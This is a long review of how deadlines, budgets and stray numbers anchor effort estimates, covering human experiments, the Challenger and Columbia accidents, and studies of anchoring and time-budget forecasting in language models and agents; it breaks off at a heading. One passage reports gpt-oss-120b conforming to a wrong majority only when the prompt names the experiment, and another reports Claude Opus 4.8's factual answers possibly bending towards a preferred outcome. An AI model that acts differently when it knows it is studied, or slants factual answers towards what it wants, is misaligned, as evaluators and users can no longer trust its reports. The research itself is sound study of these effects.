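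For one project, the altered version mentioned a preliminary budget of 10,000 dollars, or about 100 work-hours. It added that the budget was not based on any knowledge of the actual cost and that the client would extend it if necessary. The median estimate was 724 hours with the budget and 956 without it, a reduction of 24 percent. In the seminar experiment, the customer's 50 hours had cut the mean estimate by 78 percent. The two reductions can be fairly compared because the 100 hours and the 50 hours were each about a tenth of what people estimated without them, although one reduction is in medians and the other in means.

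The length of a specification also affected the companies less than the students. Students had estimated 117 hours from a one-page specification and 173 hours from the same text spread over seven pages, an increase of 48 percent. The companies gave a median of 295 hours for a three-page version and 330 for a twelve-page version of the same text, an increase of 12 percent.

The field experiment also varied a deadline, which few of the others did. Some companies read that the client expected development to start on 3 February 2008 and the system to launch on 23 February. Their median estimate was 142 work-hours, compared with 214 from companies that read nothing about the dates. Jørgensen points out that if a short schedule changes the amount of work at all, it should increase it rather than reduce it, because more people have to work at once and coordinate.

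A company could reasonably have taken the three-week schedule as a sign that the client wanted something simple, since only the budget came with a warning that it meant nothing. The experiment can't separate this explanation from anchoring or wishful thinking. It does show that a calendar deadline can lower estimates of work-hours by about a third among paid professionals who have time to think.

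It is uncertain how much weight these figures deserve. In the 2008 presentation, Jørgensen called the effects of the budget and the schedule significant and large, but the emphasis in the abstract of the paper published in 2011 is that they were much smaller than in laboratories. In a review of *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Aranda (2011) writes that most of the effects seem to be present but are often too weak to reach statistical significance. Estimates for the project with the budget ranged from 240 to 3,371 hours, so a comparison with 23 companies in each group could detect only a large shift.

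Real tenders differ from this experiment because the bidders want the work. A Norwegian public agency announced an initial budget of 25 million euros for a software project, and the bids were close to that. The cost reached about 80 million before the agency cancelled the project. The budget may have anchored the bidders' estimates, or they may have expected a higher cost and bid near the budget to win the contract.

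### Can people learn to resist?

Warnings alone have worked poorly. The customer's expectation came with an explicit instruction to ignore it, and the manager's guess came with an admission of ignorance. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, 2018) tested a more thorough intervention, a workshop of two to three hours that explained several biases, including overconfidence and anchoring, and let participants experience one in an exercise. The data cover 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries, 118 of whom attended the workshop immediately before the test.

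In the test, developers stated how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project. Some first answered whether the number was more than 1, and others whether it was less than 200. A high answer is optimistic because a faster programmer needs fewer hours.

Productivity figures varied greatly by country, so Shepperd and colleagues left out three countries when they assessed the workshop, which reduced the sample to 272. The median answer after the high question was 100 lines an hour without the workshop and 30 with it, while the median after the low question was 10 in both cases. The gap between the two groups' means was 74 lines an hour without the workshop and 25 with it, which correspond to anchoring indexes of 0.37 and 0.12.

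So the workshop group still gave answers three times as high after one question as after the other. The abstract reports an effect size of 1.19 standard deviations for the anchors and 0.72 for the workshop. The results section makes clear that 0.72 measures the difference the workshop made, but someone reading only the abstract could take it for the anchoring that remained.

Developers were also not randomly assigned to the workshop, only to the question they saw. Those without a workshop mostly came from an earlier series of experiments, and in some countries either all participants attended the workshop or none did. People who had just spent two hours hearing about overconfidence might have lowered any claim about their own speed, whether or not an anchor had influenced it. A group that attended the workshop but saw no anchor would have shown whether this happened. The developers' true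 productivity is also unknown, as is how long the improvement lasted.

Jørgensen considers removing misleading information the only really effective remedy. Jørgensen recommends that one person remove irrelevant and misleading material from the specification before others make the estimate. Nobody who knows the desired outcome should take part in the estimation. The estimators then read the omitted material and may adjust their figure only for a very good reason. If the result exceeds the client's budget, the client has to give up some functions or accept a simpler solution, but the estimate for the original job does not change.

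### Error of judgement or wish to please?

People may give anchored estimates because they misjudge the work, or because they judge it correctly but report a more welcome estimate. Aranda designed the manager's remark to make the second explanation unlikely. In it, the manager called the suggested figure a guess and asked for a better one. Participants read the remark but never met the manager, and they could not advance their careers by agreeing.

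The Sydney experiment supports the same view. The experimenters included the figures in a question, and participants lost money by staying close to them. Even their memories of the finished task shifted. A wish to please may have played some part, but it is hard to see whom people would please by overestimating their own time at a cost of five cents a second. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik also found that short periods lowered estimates whether people were judging their company's work, their own or a friend's, so pride in one's own ability can't explain all of the effect.

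The Shape of Code's *Estimation experiments* (2022) is more sceptical of the whole method, because participants who lack the expertise to estimate a task have to base their answer on something else, such as what the client wants to hear, a figure they could defend, or a round number. The essay discusses an experiment by Lucas Gren and Richard Berntsson Svensson in which one group estimated four tasks, another estimated five, and a third saw all five with a note that the last one should not be implemented. The third group's estimates were three to five weeks higher than those of the group given four tasks, while the estimates of the group given five were only one or two weeks higher. The most common answer among the students was five weeks.

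Developers in the workshop study also gave many round numbers, with 41 reporting exactly 10 lines of code an hour and nobody giving a figure ending in nine. But a preference for round numbers can't explain why people choose a different round number after a different anchor. The objection is more convincing as a reason to be cautious about the size of the effects. People who know almost nothing about a job will rely heavily on any figure in the material, and some reliance may be reasonable. This would help explain why the effects shrank when experienced companies spent days on their estimates.

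To study the social side of the effect, Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 374 developers from outsourcing companies in several countries for three experiments with irrelevant and misleading information. They also used questionnaires to measure how the developers saw themselves. According to Aranda's summary in *Software development estimation biases* (2012), developers from every country showed the bias, without strong or systematic differences between countries. The bias was larger among people with a more interdependent view of themselves, who put more emphasis on relationships and social context. These people also gave lower estimates.

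Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest three possible explanations for this finding. Interdependent people may put more emphasis on giving socially desirable answers, search harder for indirect messages in what a client writes, or find it harder to ignore irrelevant context. In the last two cases, the developer believes the estimate. The finding is also a correlation, since researchers can't assign personalities at random.

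Misjudgement alone can probably produce the effect, and social motives probably enlarge it in some people and settings. If so, a remedy that only made people more honest would leave much of the problem in place, because many people with anchored estimates were reporting what they believed.

### Bad news that stays where it is

Some people know that a project is in trouble and don't report it. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, after an experiment by Rosen and Tesser (1970), *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*. Students took a telephone message asking another participant to call home about either good or bad news. They were more likely to say what kind of news it was when it was good. The students had not caused the bad news and would not suffer from it, so fear of blame can't be the only reason people stay silent.

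In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) asked software project managers how often they biased their status reports and in which direction. The managers did so about 60 percent of the time, and optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias, so roughly four reports in ten made the project look better than the manager believed it was, and two in ten made it look worse. Bias did not differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk projects.

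The survey relied on managers' own accounts of their conduct and did not vary any deadline. It does measure the gap between what people believe and what they report, which the anchoring experiments can't. Snow, Keil and Wallace also point out that an honest manager can be wrong about a project. In their model, only 10 to 15 percent of the biased reports are accurate, in cases where a pessimistic slant happens to cancel the manager's misjudgement. Removing the slant would not make the remaining reports accurate.

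### Challenger and Columbia

The losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia left unusually full records of who had seen a risk and what happened to their warnings. Unlike an experiment, these cases offer no comparison launch without the schedule, and investigators already knew the outcome when they examined them. But the stakes were real, and in both cases the schedule was part of the discussion.

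On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the forecast cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings would not seal the booster joints properly, and they had no flight experience below 53°F. NASA officials challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April. During a break in the call, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

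Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, but the people who made the final decision never learned of their objections. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

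Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure showed the same spread. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, an engineer at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman also noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought special care might bring the rate for a mature rocket slightly below 1 in 100.

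The shuttle's later history allows a rough check. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The calculation ignores changes to the shuttle, but no plausible correction would make the managers' figure credible.

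Feynman offered two explanations for that figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to secure its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers were hardly communicating. The appendix does not establish which explanation is right, but it does describe how a schedule could change a safety judgement without anyone lying. When engineers could not finish their work fast enough for the planned launches, NASA altered the certification criteria, often with arguments that seemed logical, so that flights could still be certified in time.

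Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) devoted part of its report to schedule pressure. NASA headquarters wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The schedule had no margin for unforeseen problems, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

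Foam had also come off during a launch in October 2002. Managers did not classify that loss as an in-flight anomaly, and they allowed further launches before the investigation of its cause was due. The Board found that the countdown to Node 2 may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including how they handled this foam loss. The Board was right to be cautious, because foam had struck shuttles for years without disaster and managers had grown used to it before the Node 2 date was set. The Board was firmer about Columbia's last flight, when managers worried about how the foam strike might affect the launch schedule.

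While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage from a foam strike and presented their results to managers. The title of one slide described the test data as indicating "conservatism", which suggested a margin of safety. Near the bottom, in smaller type, the slide gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Managers had the information they needed on the slide, but its title suggested the opposite conclusion.

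The engineers also asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email that called this decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible, and warned of possible grave hazards. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, and later said he had not wanted to go outside the chain of command.

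## Do language models' estimates move towards a number in the prompt?

Employees of a web-development company gave much lower estimates for a small system when they were first asked how much the company could deliver in a week. Çalıklı and Alhamed repeated this comparison with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They grouped 704 user stories (short descriptions of features that users want) from three open-source projects into 88 specifications of eight stories each. In one prompt, they asked the models how much effort a specification required. In the other, they first asked which stories the developers could finish in a first week of 30 work-hours, and then how much effort the remaining stories required. They did not test the models as agents or compare the estimates with the time the features actually took.

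The question about the first week lowered the median estimate from 4,000 hours to 150 for GPT-4, from 2,850 to 150 for Llama and from 1,000 to 135 for Gemini. The lower estimates covered only the remaining stories, but leaving out the first week's 30 hours explains little of GPT-4's 3,850-hour drop. When another version of the prompt asked for the total effort after the question about the first week, GPT-4's median was still only 270 hours.

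The direct estimates are hard to believe, so the lower figures may not be the distorted ones. For one person, 4,000 hours is about two years of full-time work. Çalıklı and Alhamed also gave the models the specification from the human experiment. GPT-4's medians were 2,000 hours for the direct question and 120 for the question about the week, while the professionals' medians were 220 and 85. The question about the week therefore brought GPT-4's median closer to the professionals' medians. Without actual durations, the experiment can't show whether mentioning the week made the estimates more or less accurate.

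The direct estimates were also unstable. GPT-4's 4,000 hours came from prompts that cast it as a project manager whose developers would do the work. When the prompt cast it as the developer, the median was 800 hours. Much of GPT-4's original gap therefore depends on the role in the prompt, although 800 hours is still more than five times 150. Llama's median for the same direct prompts was 2,850 hours in one experiment and 4,000 in another, a difference that could be chance.

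After the question about the week, GPT-4 and Llama answered 150 hours for most of the 88 specifications, whatever features these described. Since 150 hours is exactly five 30-hour weeks, the models may have estimated how many stories fit into one week, counted the weeks needed for the rest, and multiplied by 30. Any error would then come from the estimate for the first week, and the answers need not have moved towards the number 30.

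### Longer time frames

Another experiment helps test this explanation. Çalıklı and Alhamed changed the length of the first iteration, the period mentioned in the question, from one week to two and then four. The table gives the median estimates in work-hours.

| Question | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, no time frame | 4,000 | 2,850 | 1,000 |
| First iteration of one week (30 hours) | 150 | 150 | 135 |
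| First iteration of two weeks (60 hours) | 220 | 195 | 180 |
| First iteration of four weeks (120 hours) | 360 | 360 | 300 |

The estimates for the remaining stories were more than twice as high with a four-week first iteration as with a one-week one. At a steady pace they should have been lower, because a longer first iteration leaves less work for later, so the time frame clearly influenced the estimates.

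Simple anchoring can't explain it either. When the time frame grew by 30 hours, from 30 to 60, GPT-4's median rose by 70 hours, or 2.33 times as much. This ratio is the anchoring index, and a simple pull towards a number can't raise it above 1. All the indices here are above 1, although Çalıklı and Alhamed report some of them incorrectly. Their medians give GPT-4 an index of 2.33 for both increases, not 3.50 and 2.17, and give Llama an index of 2.75 for the second increase, not 4.00.

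Multiplication accounts for such large shifts more easily. If a model assigns about three stories to the first iteration regardless of its length, its estimate for the other five will grow in proportion to that length. GPT-4's estimate rose from 150 hours to 360, whereas full proportionality would have taken it to 600. The models must therefore have allowed for some extra work in a longer iteration, but not enough. The students who estimated a friend's copying speed made a similar error. On the logarithmic scale, the index over the whole range is 0.63 for GPT-4 and Llama and 0.58 for Gemini.

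Whichever explanation is right, someone assigning work to an agent faces the same practical problem, because the length of the period in the question changed the estimate of the work. But the period was the length of a first iteration, and nobody told the models that the whole job had to fit into it. Newer models have also replaced all three, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems.

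### Trivia, slot machines and dice

Most other tests of anchoring in language models use general-knowledge questions, which have the advantage of a true answer. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested 11 models on a new set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. Sixty of the questions first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then ask for an estimate. The other 40 follow an unrelated statement. One prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks how much a pelican weighs.

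Between 22 and 61 percent of the questions showed a clear effect, depending on the model. The table gives the shares for five models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B reason at length before they answer.

| Model | After a higher-or-lower question | After an unrelated number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
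| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The totals suggest that larger models and reasoning models resist anchors better, but most of the improvement is in ignoring numbers from slot machines. After a higher-or-lower question, the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed a clear effect on 23 of 60 questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 19. The average index of the effect's strength fell somewhat more, from 0.39 to 0.28. Each column allows a comparison between models, but the two columns can't be compared directly because they use different criteria.

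A deadline is more like the number of fjords than the slot machine, because it is part of the job. A model's ability to ignore stray numbers is therefore only weak evidence that it will ignore the number of hours its principal has mentioned. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a set of tests by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and presents them in several ways within a prompt.

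The test for unrelated numbers is also rather crude, because it measures how much each answer differs, in either direction, from an answer given without the slot machine. Ordinary variation between answers therefore adds to the apparent effect. A significance test helps rule out chance but doesn't show that the answers moved towards the number.

A cleaner design keeps the wording the same and changes only the number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) used this design with a decision model called Jev, which had to sentence a shoplifter. The prompt stated the sum of two dice, from 2 to 12, before describing the crime, and Jev answered 500 times for each sum. The mean sentence rose from 6.34 months after a 2 to 6.81 months after a 12. This difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is very small, with an anchoring index of about 0.05. With thousands of answers, even a shift that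 would hardly matter to users can be statistically significant, so the size of a shift is more informative than its significance.

Numbers can also come from somebody with an interest in the result. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed seller agents to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and found that it influenced language models much as it influences people. Negotiations are closer to agents' work than trivia questions are, since a principal with a budget may also be negotiating. But a buyer can learn something from an opening price about what the seller will accept, so some movement towards it is reasonable.

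### What current models do with a random number

Jhang's experiment from November 2026 is the best source on recent models. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the main data, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two models whose weights anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They answered from memory, without tools or web search, so the experiment again tested estimates, not agents at work.

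The main test used 50 questions about factual quantities. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, whether Jhang described it as random or reliable.

Qwen3-8B nearly copied the random numbers. Its average log anchoring index was 0.946, so its answers after the high number were typically about 2.15 times its answers after the low number. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices for random numbers. The indices for Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b were not clearly above zero, though Jhang warns that this doesn't prove there was no effect. Describing the number as reliable had no consistent effect on the models' responses.

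These results are less reassuring than they look, because many of the models already knew the answers. If a model remembers how many fjords Norway has, its answer can't show how it estimates. Jhang first tried ten questions on each model, then withdrew the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash because they knew so many of the true values. Most of the questions came from SynAnchors and had been checked against earlier models, which did not know the answers.

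Bose found that anchors affected gpt-oss-120b's estimates of invented quantities but not of real ones. The random numbers in Jhang's experiment hardly moved the same model's estimates. A single model can therefore appear immune to anchoring or completely susceptible to it, depending on the questions.

Bose also tested whether the model was imitating the result of a famous experiment. Some prompts announced a study of anchoring bias, and others presented the same question as routine estimation. The announcement made no difference to anchoring, but it did affect conformity. In the classic conformity task, gpt-oss-120b followed a wrong majority 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never in the routine version. The anchoring is therefore unlikely to be imitation of a textbook result.

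An agent estimating how long a database migration will take can count the tables and measure the copying speed, but it can't recall the answer, because nobody has done this particular job before. Tests that use trivia questions therefore probably understate how much a deadline affects such an estimate, especially before the agent has inspected anything.

### How confidence limits the effect

A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the odds of one token against the other. If the correct answer's logit is 3 higher than another token's, the odds in its favour are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, compared with about 2.7 to 1 if it is 1 higher.

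Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured how an irrelevant number changes this lead. They converted 100 estimation questions to multiple choice, with nine options that included the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. One question had a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine contained one of the anchors, while in a control version a string of Xs of the same length in tokens replaced it. The measure was

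m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

and the effect of the anchor is the change in m between the two versions.

The anchor reduced m, the correct answer's lead over the anchor, in all four models tested. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the high anchor reduced it by 1.41 on average. If the correct answer originally led by 3, that reduction would leave a lead of 1.59. The odds in its favor would fall from 20 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so the model would still usually choose it. The same reduction would turn a lead of 1 into −0.41, making the anchor more likely than the correct answer.

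A model's confidence in its estimate, and not just its knowledge, limits anchoring. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when they were accurate. An agent that is sure a migration will take 40 hours may keep that estimate under any deadline, even if it is wrong. A deadline could easily change a good estimate that the agent is unsure of.

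A model's final answer can hide an anchor's effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examined the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers. Anchors mostly shifted these probabilities in the expected direction, but the size of the shift varied considerably between models.

### Following the number through the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Researchers can run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy internal values from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes. If copying a value brings back the first answer, that value helped cause the difference between the two answers.

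*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, using ten questions on which the model had shown clear anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through the layers before the middle of the network, and they mattered no more than the words that named the subject of the question. The paper concludes that anchoring is shallow, meaning that the number enters the early processing, where the model combines neighbouring words into larger meanings, and later information can dilute it. This has indirect support, because DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its written reasoning on questions where the anchor had little effect. But that could equally be because the model didn't need the anchor on questions it found easy.

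Owusu and colleagues traced whole routes through the network in two Qwen and two Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in m. They then ran the control prompt, kept the highest-ranked connections as they were, and replaced everything else with values from the run that contained the anchor. The share of the original lead that survived is

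recovered share = (m with the kept connections − m with everything replaced) / (m in the control run − m with everything replaced)

For example, suppose m is 4 in the control run and 2 in the anchored run. If m is 3.8 when the chosen connections keep their control values and everything else comes from the anchored run, those connections account for 90 percent of the difference.

Averaged over selections of different sizes, the recovered share was between 0.92 and 0.97 for connections, and between 0.60 and 0.71 for whole components selected by a comparable method. This suggests that the number influences the estimate through many ordinary routes in the model, rather than through a single "biased" part. Some of the advantage of selecting connections is to be expected, because they are smaller units than components and allow a more precise selection.

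Each layer contributed almost the same amount to the effect of low anchors as to the effect of high anchors, with correlations above 0.99. One would expect this if a model has a general mechanism that makes answers near a number in the text more likely, rather than separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates.

In Llama models, these routes lay mostly in the earlier layers, which fits the finding that anchoring is shallow. In Qwen models, they lay in the middle and later layers, so shallow anchoring may be particular to Llama. Training a model to follow instructions left the routes at about the same depth but changed which connections mattered most. A repair that disables a few connections in one version of a model might therefore fail in the next version.

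These experiments all used small models and plainly irrelevant numbers. None of them traced how a model processes a deadline, which it could use both as evidence about the job and as an irrelevant number that pulls its estimate. If both uses relied on the same internal pathways, suppressing one would damage the other.

### Do stronger models resist?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models show less anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found less in larger models and reasoning models, and Jhang notes that Takenami and colleagues also saw less in reasoning models during price negotiations. But Jhang also cites evidence that anchoring persists in stronger GPT models.

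*Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether a model's own values affect its factual answers, using questions in which a bet about a donation depends on whether the answer falls below a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, set to reason at length, showed strong anchoring to the thresholds. On a question about crochet, its answers were usually much higher with a high threshold than with a low one, even though an answer below the threshold was the good outcome in both cases. Anchoring may not fully explain this difference, because a model that preferred the good outcome would also give lower answers when the threshold was low, to stay below it.

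Among models that grade other models' work, the more capable ones aren't clearly less affected either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included an earlier score. Relative to the normal spread of grades, the effects were largest in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and GPT-4.1, a much more capable one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop in points, at about 0.7. The prompts with an earlier score also presented the task as a revision, which had its own effect, so the score explains only part of these shifts.

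Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks tested. Stronger models know more trivia, so they look resistant on factual questions regardless of how they make estimates. They can't rely on a memorised solution when they grade an answer or when a question has a wide range of defensible answers, as in the donation bets. These are the tests in which strong models still moved towards the number in the prompt, and estimating the length of a new project is more like them than like recalling the number of fjords.

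A "stronger" model may also be larger, reason for longer or have more training to follow instructions, and these changes may have different effects. The reasoning models in the SynAnchors test reasoned longest and were also among the largest, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. Training to follow instructions may even increase the effect of an anchor. In Owusu and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-trained Qwen's answers moved towards the low anchor by 14 percent of the range of options, compared with 11 percent for the version without that training. For the high anchor, the figures were 20 and 13 percent. In Llama, the training increased the effect of the low anchor and reduced that of the high one.

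## How well can agents judge the time and budget they need?

Whether a deadline makes an agent's time estimates better or worse depends on whether the agent tends to overestimate or underestimate when nobody states a limit. A tight deadline may improve the estimates of an agent that tends to say nine hours for jobs that take it three, but it increases the error of an agent that already tends to underestimate.

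Two studies from 2026 measured these tendencies without varying a deadline or budget, and they found errors in opposite directions.

### Estimates from a replayed run

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four kinds of task. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the agent pushes boxes onto targets on an 8×8 grid. In Search-R1, it answers questions that take several searches, and in SWE-bench, it tries to fix reported problems in real software. In Warehouse, a simulated supply chain, it buys and allocates stock over 24 weeks. The budget is measured in tokens for the first three tasks and in dollars, weeks and storage space for Warehouse.

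The agent first does the task without a budget constraint, while the researchers log the resources used in each turn and the outcome. They then show the same model, in a separate query, the log up to the end of the first turn and a summary of the resources used so far. The model either gives a lower and an upper bound for the budget it still needs or declares the task impossible. The researchers repeat the query for every later turn except the last. Since the run is already over, they can compare each answer with the resources the remaining turns used.

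For example, suppose a Sokoban run used 2,000 tokens, 800 of them in the first two turns. After the second turn, the correct estimate of the tokens still needed is 1,200. A range of 1,000 to 1,300 contains it, a range of 600 to 900 is too optimistic, and a range of 1,500 to 1,800 is too cautious.

Because the model works from a replayed log, making an estimate doesn't use up any of the budget it is estimating. The model is also judging a transcript, and its answer has no effect on the run. Lin and colleagues leave estimates made during the work to later research.

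Each task has a cap, such as 2,500 tokens for Sokoban and 160 turns for SWE-bench, and a run that exceeds its cap counts as a failure. On a run that fails, "impossible" is the right answer at every turn. On a run that succeeds, the score for a range is

score = (1 if R is inside the range, otherwise 0) × max(0, 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R)

where R is the budget the agent really went on to use. With R at 1,200, the range of 1,000 to 1,300 scores 1 − 300/1,200, or 0.75. A range as wide as R scores nothing, and neither does a verdict of "impossible".

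This rule can give an agent a lower score for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be 500, 1,000 or 1,500 tokens. A range that covers all three scores 0.11 on average, while a single guess of 1,000 scores 0.33. Some of the published averages are also higher than the share of ranges that contained the true figure. The formula doesn't allow this, so those averages must include something else. The hit rate, which is the share of estimates on successful runs whose range contained the true figure, is easier to interpret.

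| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

Only one model on one task reached 50 percent. Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating it (about 0.35). Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet's ranges were right more often. That comparison rests on little data, because Opus averaged fewer than two turns per question and so had only about 100 turns at which it could give an estimate.

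### Optimism and late warnings

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it, and they did so at every stage of the run. Within a task, the weaker models were more optimistic than the stronger ones.

Part of this pattern could arise without any bias toward optimistic estimates. A run expected to use 1,000 tokens can't use more than 1,000 fewer, but it can use several thousand more. If a model centres its range on the most likely token count, the range will therefore fall below the actual count more often than above it. Lin and colleagues counted the misses in each direction, but those counts don't show how large the typical underestimate was.

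The forecasts on failing runs are harder to justify. After using 60 percent of their budget, agents still treated the task as feasible in more than 70 percent of forecasts. (This is a share of forecasts, not a probability the models stated.) The share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, too late to change much.

Some warnings came early enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping every run at the first "impossible" would save between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failing runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving would be largest for GPT-5.2, but it also wrongly answered "impossible" at 6.6 percent of the turns it judged in successful runs. Opus did so at 2.2 percent, though its warnings would have stopped only 62 of 169 failing runs.

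Seeing more of the run did not reliably improve the models' forecasts. Gemini's feasibility forecasts on Sokoban were much better over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench were worse. For Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with the average cost per turn so far multiplied by the number of turns left. The models were usually more accurate than this calculation on storage space, but often not on cost. Lorko and colleagues similarly found that people's estimates were less accurate than the average of past times. Training improved the models' feasibility forecasts far more than their ranges.

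### Minutes instead of tokens

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, measures how many minutes agents expect to work. Its main test, AgentTime, contains 235 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to replications of research papers. The researchers removed the benchmarks' time limits and timed each session with a clock outside the agent's environment. Claude Fable 5 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Each agent first predicted how long a task would take, and a separate session then did the work.

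Fable overestimated its running time by a factor of about 3 and Sol by about 7. The errors were largest on short tasks, and some forecasts for tasks of several hours were about right. An earlier workshop paper, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found overestimates of 4 to 7 times with a different harness and mostly shorter tasks.

An agent that gives up early will seem to have overestimated, because it predicted the time for the whole job but did only part of it. The researchers checked for this by looking only at runs that scored at least 95 percent. Fable still overestimated by a factor of 3.1 on these runs and Sol by a factor of 9.9, so giving up can't explain the result. Sol's higher factor may just mean that agents complete the short, easy tasks.

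An earlier experiment with older models suggests that agents misjudge time because they tend to guess about the same duration whatever the task. The experiment used ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Before starting, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both models usually guessed about an hour and a half, and Claude's average was closer because its runs happened to last about that long. On the runs that Claude finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated as badly as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

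The researchers measured this with the slope of predicted time against actual time on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions grow in proportion to actual times, and a slope of 0 would mean that every task gets the same prediction. The slope was 0.24 for Claude and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. When one Claude run took ten times as long as another, its predicted time was typically only about 1.7 times as long (10^0.24).

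More information did not improve the forecasts in a later round on ProgramBench with Claude Opus 5 and Sol. In some sessions the agent saw only the task, in others it also saw the documentation, and in others it could inspect the program with tools. Sol's forecasts got longer with more information.

The agents' forecasts also didn't account for the harness they ran in. In Codex, Sol stopped after about 30 minutes on ProgramBench tasks, almost regardless of difficulty. GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Yet Fable and Sol each gave similar forecasts in both harnesses, although Sol's varied more between repetitions.

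### Wording, workers and clocks

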